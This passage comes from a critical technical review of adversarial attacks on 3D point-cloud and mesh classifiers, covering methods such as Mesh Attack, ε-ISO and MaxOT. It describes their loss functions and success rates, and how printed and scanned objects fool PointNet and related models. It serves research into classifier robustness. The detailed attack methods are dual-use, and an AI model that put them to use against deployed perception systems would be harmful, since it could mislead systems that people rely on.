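Tsai and colleagues turned their clouds into meshes with a method called Screened Poisson reconstruction, which works roughly like this:

1. The software needs a normal at every point, to know which side is outside. Since the attack has moved the points, Tsai and colleagues estimate each normal by averaging those of the nearest points in the original cloud.
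2. The software fits a smooth function to the space around the object, so that the function's value separates inside from outside and its changes agree with the points and normals.
3. It covers the boundary between inside and outside with triangles, which gives a closed mesh.

Wen and colleagues used Points2Surf, a neural network that estimates how far each location is from the surface and on which side.

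With 1,024 random points on the 10 cm box, each point is on average about 4 mm from its nearest neighbour. If the attack raises one point by 0.8 mm and lowers a neighbour 4 mm away by the same amount, a surface through both points tilts by about 22°. Such movements across a whole face make it visibly bumpy, although each point moves less than a millimetre.

A denser cloud makes this worse. Wen and colleagues used 10,000 points for their surface tests, which on the box would put nearest neighbours about 1.2 mm apart. The same two movements would then tilt the surface by more than 50°. The software can reduce this roughness by fitting the points less closely, but that averages the raised and lowered points together and flattens the pattern that fooled the model.

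Isolated outliers are just as fragile. Suppose the software turns a point 8 mm above the face into a cone with a base 8 mm wide. If a program draws 1,024 new points at random from the whole box, about two will land on the cone, but there's only about a 3% chance that any will land within a millimetre of the tip. The printed box would have an obvious spike, but the new points would usually miss its tip, whose height had raised PointNet's maximum.

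Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a vase. The KNN attack and GeoA3 make small changes to its point cloud, but these become heavy surface noise in the rebuilt meshes, which also makes the vase hard to print.

### What survived

Wen and colleagues rebuilt and resampled clouds from the KNN attack and from their own surface version of GeoA3. They used every ModelNet40 test object that the classifiers had labelled correctly, with random target labels. These were the success rates after resampling:

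| Classifier | KNN attack | GeoA3, surface version |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| PointNet++ | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| DGCNN | 4.2% | 8.2% |

These figures only partly support Zhang and colleagues' statement that success fell from 100% to under 10% in most cases. Three of the six rates are under 10%, and neither PointNet rate is. Zhang and colleagues' comparison repeats these six figures, so it isn't separate evidence.

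The 100% comes from a different experiment, a digital test in which Wen and colleagues used the basic version of GeoA3 to attack PointNet with 1,024-point clouds from ten categories. The resampling test used the surface version and 10,000-point clouds from all 40 categories, so the two results aren't a true before-and-after comparison. The KNN attack may also have started from a lower success rate, since it averaged about 72% for random targets in Tsai and colleagues' digital test on PointNet++. Wen and colleagues applied their own reconstruction procedure to the KNN clouds, and a different method might have given that attack a somewhat higher or lower rate.

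None of this casts much doubt on the collapse, because a drop to between 4% and 20% is large from any plausible starting point. Wen and colleagues describe their method as only a small step towards attacks on surfaces.

Tsai and colleagues also printed several objects on a desktop 3D printer, scanned them and reported that the attack remained effective. Wen and colleagues printed 15 objects in resin, and 11 of them (73%) still fooled PointNet after scanning. According to Zhang and colleagues, both groups printed meshes that had already fooled a classifier in the pseudo-physical test.

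Only about one in five PointNet attacks qualified for printing. If the 15 printed objects were typical of the successful attacks, about 14% of all attacks (0.197 × 0.73) would produce a working print. The 73% success rate for printed objects is uncertain, since with a sample of 15 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. Still, at least four in five attacks failed in software, while about a quarter of those that were printed and scanned failed at that stage.

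### Adding sticks and bending the surface

Another option is to make larger changes. In *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds*, Liu, Yu and Su distinguish "distributional" attacks, which move points by small amounts on or near the surface, from "shape" attacks, which visibly deform it. They propose three shape attacks, and in each they try to connect the changed points to the rest of the object so that no point is an outlier.

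The first, perturbation resampling, partly builds reconstruction into the attack. After every gradient step, it estimates a surface from the moved points, then spreads the 500 points that least affect the loss evenly over that surface. If the attack stretches an area, the resampled points fill the gap.

The adversarial sticks attack chooses the 100 points that affect the loss most and moves them as an ordinary attack would. It then joins each one to the nearest part of the original surface with a straight line and moves other points onto these lines, so the 100 points become the ends of sticks instead of outliers. The lines have no thickness, so anyone printing the object would have to thicken them, and a scanner might still miss the thinner ones.

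Adversarial sinks bend the surface smoothly. The attack places 30 sink points and moves them, and each sink pulls the nearby part of the cloud towards it. A point x moves by

tanh( sum over sinks of [ (s − x) × exp( −(r / μ)² ) ] )

where s is the sink's current position and r is the distance from x to the place where the sink started. The tanh function limits how far the point can go. The width μ is seven times the average distance between nearest neighbours, which on the 10 cm box is about 2.7 cm. At that distance from its starting place, a sink has 37% of its full pull, and at twice the distance it has about 2%. Neighbouring points therefore move together, and each sink bends a patch several centimetres across.

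Liu, Yu and Su ran untargeted, white-box attacks on more than 2,000 ModelNet40 objects. All their tests were digital. Against PointNet with no defence, the shape attacks succeeded 94% to almost 100% of the time. When a filter removed outliers first, they still succeeded 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 47% to 57% for three distributional attacks.

### Do physical attacks have to be visible?

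Liu, Yu and Su argue from these results that an attack which is both effective and imperceptible would be very difficult to carry out physically. They say that small changes spread over an object are too easy to remove or ignore, so a physical attack needs large changes concentrated in a few places. They suggest keeping distributional attacks for digital use and using shape attacks on real objects before a sensor captures them. In *Adaptive Local Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Clouds for Augmented Reality*, Liu, Zheng and Wang (2023) also favour local changes, arguing that clouds altered all over are hard to rebuild as real objects. They choose which regions to alter by using Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure how much each region contributes to the classifier's output.

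The low success rates after reconstruction are better evidence for the argument than Liu, Yu and Su's own experiments, which removed some points but left the others exactly where the attacker had put them. Removing 200 of the 1,024 points at random only reduced the success of one distributional attack on PointNet from 99.1% to 98.4%. Reconstruction and scanning replace every point, which is a much harsher test. It could also hurt the shape attacks, particularly the sticks.

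Liu, Yu and Su also tested two attacks, with different limits on how far points could move, against a PointNet protected by outlier removal. Perturbation resampling succeeded 74% of the time with the tightest limit, while an ordinary gradient attack succeeded 62% of the time with a limit three times as large. The comparison isn't exact, because resampling moves points too, but it suggests that moving neighbouring points together can matter more than moving them far.

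The claim that changes must be concentrated is even weaker, because Zhang and colleagues' mesh attack can move every vertex of an object, and most of its printed objects still fooled PointNet. But Miao and colleagues saw distortion in that attack's results, which supports the other half of the argument.

It is harder to settle whether an effective change has to be visible, and Liu, Yu and Su didn't test this with observers. Their argument is convincing for points that move independently, because reconstruction either roughens the surface or smooths the movements away. It applies less well to broad, shallow deformations. If one face of the 10 cm box bulged by 2 mm, the change would affect about 170 sampled points, and someone who picked up the box might not notice. But 2 mm is only slightly more than the typical random noise added to PointNet's training data, so the classifier might not react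 to it either.

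## Moving the vertices of a mesh directly

Rebuilding a surface from altered points destroys most attacks on point clouds, so Zhang and colleagues developed Mesh Attack, which moves the vertices of a mesh directly without changing which vertices form each triangle. The result is already a mesh, so it can be printed without reconstructing a surface.

The classifier still takes points as input, so at every step of the optimisation Mesh Attack samples a new cloud from the current surface, passes it to the classifier and uses the gradients to move the vertices. A pattern that relied on particular points would stop working at the next step, when those points are gone. The KNN attack used a milder form of this resampling, drawing random subsets from a single cloud.

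### From a sampled point to three vertices

To sample a point, the program picks a triangle at random, with larger triangles more likely, and then picks three random positive weights that add up to one. If the triangle's corners are a, b and c, the point is

p = w₁a + w₂b + w₃c

The program holds the weights fixed while it computes the gradients. If a moves slightly, p moves in the same direction by w₁ times as much, so by the chain rule

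gradient at a = w₁ × gradient at p

The same holds for b with w₂ and c with w₃. A vertex's full gradient is the sum of these shares over every sampled point in the triangles that meet at that vertex.

For example, a horizontal triangle might have corners a = (0, 0, 0), b = (4, 0, 0) and c = (0, 4, 0), in millimetres. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a sampled point at (1.2, 0.8, 0). If the loss would fall by 10 for each millimetre that this point rose, it would fall by 5 for each millimetre that a rose, by 3 for b and by 2 for c. If the attack raises the corners in proportion to these effects, by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 mm, a point with the original weights rises by 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 mm. The next sample almost certainly won't include that point, but one at the centre of the triangle would have risen by 0.33 mm, so the change still reaches the classifier.

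When the attack moves a vertex, the triangles that share it tilt too. The attack therefore can't leave a stray point off the surface, but it can pull a vertex out into a spike.

Each step gives the attacker little information about any one vertex. When 2,000 triangles cover the 10 cm box, their edges are about 8 mm long, and only about three of the 1,024 sampled points land on the triangles around a given vertex. But the attack runs 1,500 steps at each penalty weight, during which several thousand different points land on those triangles.

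### Three penalties and a cap

Mesh Attack minimises

attack loss + c × (1.0 × Chamfer + 0.5 × Laplacian + 0.2 × edge)

The attack loss is cross-entropy, and a ten-step binary search chooses c between 0 and 80.

The Chamfer term keeps the altered surface near the original by comparing point clouds sampled from the two meshes. Zhang and colleagues found that this term alone left self-intersections and sometimes "flying vertices" far from the rest of the surface, so they added the other two terms to deal with both faults.

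The Laplacian loss penalises a vertex for being far from the average position of its neighbours:

Laplacian = sum over vertices v of ‖ v − average of v's neighbours ‖²

The loss is zero on a flat, evenly divided face. Raising one vertex by 3 mm adds 9 mm² for that vertex and a total of about 1.5 mm² for its six neighbours. A vertex that rises together with its neighbours contributes nothing itself, so the loss penalises isolated spikes much more than broad swellings.

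Zhang and colleagues call the last term an edge length loss, but their formula measures angles:

edge = sum over edges of (cos θ + 1)²

Here θ is the angle between the two triangles that share an edge. When the triangles lie flat, θ is 180° and the edge adds nothing to the loss. A right angle adds 1, and two triangles folded completely together add 4, so the loss discourages creases and folds.

Unlike GeoA3's curvature term, these two smoothness losses are computed from the altered mesh alone, so they penalise sharp edges that the box already had. About 145 of its 3,000 mesh edges run along the edges of the cube, and each adds 1 to the edge loss before the attack changes anything. Bending all the remaining edges by 30° would add only about 50 in total.

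The cap limits how far any vertex can move. If a movement exceeds the cap, the attack shortens it but keeps its direction. The main experiments used a cap of 0.1, which is 8.7 mm on the 10 cm box.

### What each part contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested these choices by attacking PointNet with 25 objects from each of ten categories, using meshes with 8,000 triangles and clouds of 8,000 points. The full attack succeeded in 85.4% of attempts.

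Removing the Chamfer loss raised the success rate to 96.6%, as expected when an attack has more freedom. Removing the edge loss made almost no difference (85.8%). But removing the Laplacian loss lowered success to 74.7%, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps smoothing spreads each movement over a wider area, so the next sample is more likely to include it. However, in Miao and colleagues' attack, which uses the same loss, removing it slightly raised success against PointNet, from 98.5% to 98.7%. The Laplacian loss may therefore help only in combination with Zhang and colleagues' other settings.

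The meshes made with all three losses looked smoother in the published pictures, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure smoothness or ask observers about it.

The number of triangles mattered more than any single loss. The attack's success rate was 86.6% with 500 triangles, 96.3% with 2,000, 85.4% with 8,000 and 46.7% with 32,000. Coarse meshes lose the detail of complicated objects, and the finest ones deformed in unexpected ways. Zhang and colleagues recommend using between 2,000 and 8,000 triangles.

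Sampling fewer points also made the attack more successful but the objects less natural. With 2,000 points on the 8,000 triangles, success was 97.2%, compared with 85.4% for 8,000 points. This may be partly because the sampling routine passes back the gradient of only one point per triangle. If the triangles were equal in size, about 37% of 8,000 random points would share a triangle with an earlier point and be ignored, compared with about 12% of 2,000 points.

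The cap had the largest effect:

| Cap | On the 10 cm box | Success against PointNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.7 mm | 5.5% |
| 0.04 | 3.5 mm | 23.8% |
| 0.06 | 5.2 mm | 54.4% |
| 0.08 | 6.9 mm | 74.1% |
| 0.1 | 8.7 mm | 85.4% |

Zhang and colleagues say that with a very small cap, the objects look like ordinary things with slight wear. This is close to what a stealthy attacker wants, but the attacks seldom worked. When the cap was too large, most of the objects had flying vertices. Mesh Attack avoids the losses of reconstruction, but it still has to change the shape considerably, at least for a targeted attack.

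### Results by computer and in print

For the main pseudo-physical test, Zhang and colleagues used meshes with 2,000 triangles, random target labels and white-box access. An earlier version of their paper gave results for the unrepaired ModelNet40 files and a cap of 0.08, and Miao and colleagues later ran the attack themselves:

| Classifier | Earlier version | Later version | Run by Miao and colleagues |
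|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 88.1% |
| PointNet++ | 94.4% | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| DGCNN | 81.4% | 59.4% | 66.8% |

The PointNet and PointNet++ results agree well, and both are far above the 6% to 20% that the KNN attack and GeoA3 achieved against these classifiers after reconstruction. The DGCNN result is less certain because the attack's success rate fell by 22 percentage points between the two versions, even though a larger cap and repaired meshes should both have helped it.

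Miao and colleagues measured an average Chamfer distance of 0.0054 for Mesh Attack on PointNet, 0.0066 for GeoA3 and 0.0034 for the KNN attack. Larger changes therefore don't fully explain Mesh Attack's improvement over GeoA3.

Because the output is a mesh, Zhang and colleagues could also test it on MeshNet, a classifier that takes triangles instead of points as input. This was a black-box test, since they had optimised the objects against point-cloud classifiers. MeshNet classified 91.9% of unaltered test objects correctly, but only 25.5% to 30.9% of the adversarial meshes, depending on which classifier the attack had used. The altered shapes therefore seem to cause errors in more than one kind of model.

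Zhang and colleagues give no MeshNet accuracy for meshes with random bumps of the same size, so some of the drop might occur with any damage of that size. The figures are also the same in both versions of the paper, although the attack's settings changed, so they probably come from the earlier settings. Kang, Li and Zhou, in *TPAM* (2024), have since attacked several mesh classifiers in white-box and black-box tests, with stealth as one of their aims.

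Zhang and colleagues printed 15 objects on an UP BOX Plus and scanned them with a HandySCAN 700. Twelve of the scans fooled PointNet, but all 15 objects came from attacks that had already succeeded digitally. With so few objects, the share of successful meshes that still fool PointNet after printing and scanning could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

Wen and colleagues' GeoA3 succeeded with 11 out of 15 printed objects, only one fewer than Mesh Attack, so there is no good evidence that Mesh Attack survives printing better. Its advantage is in the digital tests, before the objects are printed.

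### Spikes and self-intersections

Miao and colleagues argue from pictures, without a test with observers, that people would easily notice the distortion in Mesh Attack's objects. The pictures show spikes, large deformations and patches where the surface passes through itself. This distortion is unlikely to come from a faulty copy of the attack, because Miao and colleagues' success rates are close to Zhang and colleagues' own on two of the three classifiers.

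Self-intersections can also stop an adversarial object from working once it is printed. Before printing, software slices the mesh into layers and decides which parts of each layer are solid. Where two surfaces cross, inside and outside become ambiguous, and the software may leave a hole or fill a gap. A scanner records only the outermost surface of the printed object. A pseudo-physical test samples points from every triangle, including those buried inside the object, so an attack can succeed in the test by using points that no scanner would capture.

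Miao and colleagues blame such faults for the poor physical results of earlier attacks, but they printed only their own objects, so they have no direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues' 12 successes show that many Mesh Attack objects can be printed and scanned, though such faults may have caused some of the three failures.

The three losses allow these faults partly because they are only penalties, which the attack can accept in order to succeed. When an object is hard to attack, the binary search lowers their weight c, possibly almost to zero, so the shapes that most need smoothing get the least. The cap on vertex movement always applies, but at 8.7 mm it lets a vertex of the 10 cm box move further than the length of an edge, and two neighbouring vertices can move that far in opposite directions.

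A few bad spots also add little to the penalties. One spike as tall as the cap allows would add about 0.00001 to the Chamfer distance, which averages 0.0054. The edge loss can't exceed 4 for any edge, however badly the surface folds there. Its gradient is strongest when two triangles meet at 60° and falls to zero as they fold shut, so it does little to reopen a complete fold.

Self-intersections can occur without any sharp fold. If the upper surface of a 5 mm thick shelf sinks by 3 mm and the lower surface rises by 3 mm, the two surfaces pass through each other by 1 mm. If both bend gently, each vertex stays near its neighbours and each edge stays almost flat, so the Laplacian and edge losses remain low. The Chamfer distance understates the movement because it uses the distance to the nearest original surface. A point from the upper surface has moved 3 mm but is only 2 mm from the original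 lower surface. None of the three losses penalises crossings between triangles from different parts of the mesh.

Stronger smoothing would reduce self-intersection but make the attack less successful. When Miao and colleagues weakened the edge loss in their attack, large areas of self-intersection appeared, while weakening the Laplacian loss caused uneven patches and smaller intersections. They give the edge loss four times the weight of the Laplacian loss, whereas Zhang and colleagues' Mesh Attack gives it less than half the weight of the Laplacian loss. The two attacks differ in other ways, but this may be one reason why Mesh Attack's surfaces intersect themselves so often. Raising the edge weight to 20 times its usual value cut the success rate of Miao and colleagues' attack against PointNet from 98.5% to 63.0%.

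*Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) instead gives the attacker fewer things to move. It surrounds a point cloud with a coarse cage and moves the cage's vertices, so whole regions of the cloud shift together. In a small study, ten people compared the results of five attacks on 100 samples and consistently found the cage-based ones more plausible. The attack still works on points, so the researchers had to reconstruct a mesh before printing anything.

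## The ε-isometric attack, which limits changes in Gaussian curvature

Mesh Attack's penalties measure how far the altered surface lies from the original and how rough it is. Miao and colleagues think natural-looking attacks have been hard to make largely because researchers lacked a good measure of how natural a 3D shape looks. They proposed measuring how much the attack stretches the surface, and designed a mesh attack based on this measure, called the ε-isometric (ε-ISO) attack.

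### Bending without stretching

If you draw a line on a sheet of paper and roll the sheet into a tube, the line may curve, but its length stays the same. Two surfaces are isometric if some map between them preserves the length of every curve in this way. Inflating a balloon, by contrast, lengthens any line drawn on it.

Spikes stretch a surface too. If an attack pulls one vertex of the 10 cm box out by 5 mm, and its neighbours are 8 mm away, the path from one neighbour over the vertex to the opposite neighbour grows from 16 mm to almost 19 mm.

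Keeping every length exactly would leave an attacker little freedom, so Miao and colleagues define a looser condition. They consider a diffeomorphism, which is a smooth one-to-one map with a smooth inverse, from a surface S to a surface S̃. The map is ε-isometric if there is a constant n such that every local curve C on S satisfies

(1 − nε) × length of C < length of C̃ < (1 + nε) × length of C

where C̃ is the matching curve on S̃. If nε is 0.02, a 50 mm line on the box may end up anywhere between 49 and 51 mm long. The definition puts no limit on n, so ε alone doesn't fix how much stretching is allowed.

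An optimiser can't measure every curve on an object at every step. Miao and colleagues therefore use Gaussian curvature as a substitute. Gauss proved that this curvature depends only on lengths within the surface, so isometric surfaces have the same Gaussian curvature at matching points. Miao and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes a claim in the opposite direction. If a diffeomorphism takes each point v to a point v′, and

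| K(v) − K(v′) | < ε at every point v

where K is the Gaussian curvature, then the theorem claims that the two surfaces are ε-isometric. Gauss's result doesn't imply this, so the claim depends entirely on their own proof.

### Measuring curvature from angles

One way to picture Gaussian curvature is to plot the direction a small patch of surface faces at each point as a point on a sphere of radius one. The curvature is the area these plotted points cover divided by the area of the patch, in the limit as the patch shrinks to a point.

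A flat face points in only one direction, so its curvature is zero. On a tube, the direction changes around the tube but not along it, so the directions trace a line with no area and the curvature is also zero. For a ball of radius 5 cm, the directions cover the whole unit sphere. The ball's curvature is the unit sphere's area divided by the ball's surface area, which is 0.04 per cm².

A mesh consists of flat triangles, so all its Gaussian curvature sits at the vertices. Miao and colleagues calculate it as

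K(v) = ( 2π − sum of the triangles' angles at v ) / A(v)

Here A(v) is the area around the vertex, bounded by lines joining the centres of the triangles that meet there. The top of the fraction is the angle deficit. Around a vertex in the middle of a flat face, the angles add up to 360°, or 2π radians, so the deficit is zero. At a corner of the box, three right angles meet, and the deficit is 90°. A vertex partway along one of the box's edges has no deficit, because the angles on each of the two faces add up to 180°. (Paper can fold over that edge without stretching, but it can't cover the corner smoothly.)

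Miao and colleagues write that a more curved surface has a smaller angle sum and a larger Gaussian curvature. That is true of domes and corners, but at a saddle the angles add up to more than 360° and the curvature is negative.

### What it costs to raise one vertex

Six equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 form a flat hexagon. The six 60° angles at the centre add up to 360°, so the angle deficit there is zero.

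Raising the centre by 0.2 lengthens the six edges that meet there from 1 to 1.02, but the outer edges stay the same length, so each angle at the centre narrows to about 58.7°. The six angles add up to 352.3°, which leaves a deficit of 7.7°, or about 0.134 radians. The area A is about 0.866, so the curvature at the centre rises from zero to 0.155.

The attack penalises the squared change:

curvature loss = average over vertices of ( K(v′) − K(v) )²

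The raised vertex contributes 0.155² = 0.024 before averaging. If the hexagon is part of a larger flat sheet, each of the six neighbouring vertices contributes about 0.0007. The triangles' outer angles widen as their central angles narrow, so the angles around each neighbour add up to 361.3°, which makes the curvature there slightly negative.

The penalty rises steeply with the vertex's height. Raising the vertex by 0.4 instead of 0.2 makes the penalty about 13 times as large, while raising it by only 0.1 reduces the penalty to about a fifteenth. The loss strongly discourages tall spikes but barely discourages shallow ripples. Unlike Mesh Attack's smoothness losses, it does not penalise the object's original corners, because it compares each vertex's curvature with its curvature before the attack.

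The penalty also depends on the size of the object. If the hexagon shrinks to half its width, its angles stay the same but its area falls to a quarter, so the curvature is four times as large and the penalty 16 times as large. Miao and colleagues report an average loss of 0.0004 for their attack on PointNet, but they don't state what scale they used. If the 10 cm box had 2,000 triangles and its coordinates were scaled to fit a sphere of radius one, raising a single vertex by 1.7 mm would add about 0.3 to the average, several hundred times the reported value. The reported figure is therefore useful for comparing attacks that they measured in the same way, but it can't be converted to millimetres.

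Other researchers have used similar measures. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) uses the same angle deficits to judge the smoothness of altered face meshes. *Topo-ADV* (2026), an attack on point clouds, makes a rough estimate of curvature from each point's neighbours and penalises changes in that estimate.

### The full objective

In its basic form, ε-ISO minimises

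attack loss + β × (1.0 × curvature + 0.2 × Laplacian + 0.8 × edge)

The last two terms are smoothness losses of the kinds Mesh Attack also uses. Miao and colleagues include them to prevent self-intersections, which the curvature loss can't do alone. When a sheet of paper is folded along a straight crease, the angles around every point still add up to 360°, so the curvature loss stays at zero however sharp the fold is.

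Unlike Mesh Attack, ε-ISO has no Chamfer term, and Miao and colleagues mention no cap on how far a vertex may move. Only the curvature term compares the altered object with the original, and it compares bending rather than position.

The attack samples 1,024 points from the mesh and runs 250 optimisation steps. The weight β starts at 1,500, and a binary search adjusts it. In white-box, targeted, pseudo-physical tests, this basic version succeeded in 98.45% of attempts against PointNet, 99.58% against PointNet++ and 84.16% against DGCNN. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* later reported 98.66% for ε-ISO on PointNet. This independently supports the high success rate, although the later study mainly used untargeted attacks, which are easier.

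### Changing the weights

Miao and colleagues varied the weight of each of the three penalties. Raising the curvature weight made the success rate fall quickly. Lowering it increased both the Chamfer distance and the curvature change, and the objects in their pictures became visibly irregular.

For the two smoothness losses they give full figures:

| Weight, as a multiple of the usual value | Laplacian, PointNet | Laplacian, DGCNN | Edge, PointNet | Edge, DGCNN |
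|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 85.1% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| 0.1 | 98.7% | 84.8% | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 98.5% | 84.2% | 98.5% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 69.8% | 89.3% | 65.9% |
| 10 | 78.0% | 60.5% | 78.4% | 56.9% |
| 20 | 69.5% | 52.5% | 63.0% | 42.4% |

Raising the smoothing weights to their usual values barely lowers the attack's success rate, but raising them further lowers it quickly, especially against DGCNN. The usual weights therefore give about as much smoothness as the attacker can get without a large drop in success rate.

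It's unclear why the drop is so large. Dividing β by twenty would cancel a twentyfold increase in the edge weight and weaken the other two penalties, so the attack should succeed about as often as before. Miao and colleagues don't say whether they repeated the search for β at each setting. The drop suggests they kept β fixed or the search couldn't lower it far enough.

They also replaced Gaussian curvature with mean curvature, the average of the two principal curvatures. Unlike Gaussian curvature, mean curvature changes when a flat sheet is rolled into a tube. The resulting objects looked less smooth and less natural in their pictures. They attribute this to Theorem 1 covering Gaussian curvature but not mean curvature, so their explanation depends on the theorem being sound. The comparison is also limited, because they give no success rates or distances for the mean-curvature version and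 didn't ask observers to judge the objects.

### MaxOT: searching for the worst poses

A scanned object seldom reaches the classifier in exactly the pose that the attacker planned for. EOT deals with this by averaging over random transformations, but Miao and colleagues found that objects made with EOT still failed under some of them. Their alternative, MaxOT, looks for the transformations that harm the attack most:

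minimise over M′:  [ max over T* of ( average over t in T* of CE( t(S(M′)), y ) ) ] + β · R(M′, M)

Here t is a transformation such as a rotation, and T* is a set chosen from all the allowed transformations. As before, S samples a point cloud from the altered mesh M′. CE is the cross-entropy loss for the target label y, and R is the weighted sum of the three penalties.

This is a minimax problem. The inner step searches for transformations that make the attack fail, and the outer step changes the mesh so that the attack still works under them. Miao and colleagues took the idea from adversarial training, in which a defender trains a model on the inputs most likely to fool it.

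For example, suppose the classifier gives the target label a probability of 90% in three poses of an object and 12% in a fourth. The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability, so the losses are about 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1, which average 0.6. A second object with a probability of 55% in every pose also has an average loss of 0.6. EOT scores the two objects equally, although the second fools the classifier in all four poses and the first probably fails in one. If MaxOT finds the worst pose, it scores the first object at 2.1 and the second at 0.6.

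Taken literally, the formula reaches its maximum when T* contains only the single worst transformation, because adding a milder one lowers the average. Miao and colleagues want several because the loss has many separate peaks. If the attack fixes the object's weakness in one pose, it may still fail in a very different one. They get this variety from the search procedure, which finds harmful transformations one at a time:

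1. It starts with a record of some transformations and their losses.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the record. This is a statistical model that predicts the loss for any untried transformation and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
3. It chooses the untried transformation with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which its loss would exceed the highest loss so far, counting any shortfall as zero.
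4. From there, it takes gradient steps that change the transformation's parameters, such as the angles of a rotation, to make the loss higher still.
5. It keeps the final transformation, adds the ones it tried along the way to the record, and returns to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of Bayesian optimisation, and they help the search avoid starting where every nearby transformation is mild. Suppose the highest loss so far is 2.0. The model predicts a loss of 1.9 for one rotation, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1.5 for another, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The expected improvement is about 0.01 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The search therefore tries the second rotation, which has a lower predicted loss but is more likely to be much worse for the attack.

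The published pseudocode describes step 4 as gradient ascent but subtracts the gradient, which would make each transformation milder. The rest of the method requires stronger transformations, so this is probably a misprint.

Miao and colleagues reason that an object that withstands the most harmful transformations will also withstand milder ones. Their approach works only if the search finds the worst transformations and the attack can succeed under them.

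### Results under rotation

Miao and colleagues name rotations, projections and missing parts as examples of physical transformations, but their comparison with EOT uses only rotations. They also tested a version of MaxOT that starts each search at a random rotation instead of using Bayesian optimisation.

| Classifier | EOT | MaxOT, random starts | Full MaxOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 76.20% | 80.59% | 82.50% |
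| PointNet++ | 74.28% | 81.09% | 84.14% |
| DGCNN | 65.72% | 70.25% | 72.40% |

MaxOT's advantage over EOT is six to ten percentage points. Roughly two-thirds of that advantage remains with random starts, so most of it comes from seeking out harmful rotations. Bayesian optimisation adds two or three points.

The results have no error bars, but the experiments used every test object that the classifier had labelled correctly, about 2,200 for PointNet. With that many objects, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between EOT and full MaxOT. The smaller gain from Bayesian optimisation is less certain for any one classifier, but it appears in all three classifiers.

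The paper doesn't give the range of angles or explain how the researchers chose the test rotations. This matters because a small turn about the vertical axis is much easier to withstand than an arbitrary rotation.

Miao and colleagues also call MaxOT more efficient because it reached a higher success rate in a few iterations than EOT did in many. But searching for the harmful rotations takes extra computation, and they don't report running times.

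By the paper's own measures, the objects made to withstand rotation were less faithful to the originals:

| Classifier | Chamfer distance, basic attack | Chamfer distance, MaxOT | Curvature change, basic attack | Curvature change, MaxOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.0031 | 0.0074 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 |
| PointNet++ | 0.0040 | 0.0094 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |
| DGCNN | 0.0032 | 0.0067 | 0.0009 | 0.0039 |

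The Chamfer distance at least doubled for every classifier, and the curvature change against DGCNN more than quadrupled. The objects made with EOT had almost the same values as those made with MaxOT, so MaxOT's higher success rate doesn't seem to come from larger changes. No version of ε-ISO achieved both the lowest distortion and the robustness to rotation. With textures, too, robustness to more views required larger changes.

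### Transfer to other classifiers

In a black-box test, Miao and colleagues made objects to fool one classifier and gave them to the other two:

| Made to fool | Success on PointNet | Success on PointNet++ | Success on DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | – | 47.6% | 35.8% |
| PointNet++ | 32.9% | – | 51.2% |
| DGCNN | 55.4% | 62.7% | – |

The average is just under half, compared with about 13% for the KNN attack and GeoA3. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to ε-ISO keeping the object's geometry intact, without outliers or unusual distortions. They leave out Mesh Attack, the closest rival, so the test can't show how much of the gain comes from the curvature loss and how much from attacking a mesh instead of a point cloud.

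The figures for the older attacks also suggest that this test counted success differently. After reconstruction, KNN objects made to fool DGCNN succeeded in only 4.2% of targeted attempts, yet such objects fooled PointNet++ in 32.2% of transfer attempts. It would be strange for an attack to work nearly eight times as well on a classifier it wasn't designed for. The transfer test may have counted any wrong label as a success, or skipped the reconstruction. The paper doesn't specify, so the transfer rates aren't comparable with the targeted success rates.

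### The printing test

For the physical test, Miao and colleagues chose 50 MaxOT objects at random from the rotation experiment against PointNet, together with the 50 matching objects made with EOT. They printed all 100 on a Stratasys J850 Prime, scanned them with an EinScan-SE and gave the scans to PointNet.

| Method | Rotation test by computer | Printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|
| EOT | 76.20% | 72.36% |
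| MaxOT | 82.50% | 80.12% |

Both methods lost only a few percentage points. Miao and colleagues show six of the successful prints, including a chair that PointNet labelled a cup, a tent it labelled a vase and a table it labelled a bench.

The percentages can't come from one trial per object. With 50 objects, each success adds two percentage points, so the result could be 80% or 82% but not 80.12%. Miao and colleagues must have classified at least some objects more than once, or calculated the rate in some other way. They may have scanned each object in several poses, or drawn several random sets of 1,024 points from one scan. The paper doesn't give the number of scans or explain how they combined the results. If every object had the same number of trials, each would need at least 33 to produce both percentages.

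Repeated trials on one object tend to agree, so they add much less information than new objects would. If the uncertainty is close to that of 50 separate trials, MaxOT's true rate on printed objects could plausibly be between about 66% and 90%. The gap between the methods equals about four objects out of 50. Using matching objects makes the comparison fairer, and the result agrees with the much larger computer test, but the prints alone are weak evidence that MaxOT is better.

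The overall success rate also depends on whether the 50 objects included attacks that had already failed digitally. The objects were described as randomly chosen, which suggests that they did, and in that case the overall rate is about 80%. If the researchers chose only from successful attacks, as Zhang and colleagues did for Mesh Attack, it would be closer to 66% (0.825 × 0.80).

Miao and colleagues state that none of the earlier attacks kept its effect well once printed and scanned, but they give no physical success rates for those attacks.

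## Whether matching curvature preserves distances and appearance

Miao and colleagues justify the curvature loss with Theorem 1, in which they claim that a map that changes Gaussian curvature by less than ε at every point changes lengths only slightly. A standard textbook example shows that this is false. The theorem is worded the same way in the preprint and the published conference version, and a search turned up no correction or reply. The application of the textbook example to Theorem 1 and the criticism below of its proof are therefore original to this report, and no reviewer has checked them.

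### Equal curvature, different lengths

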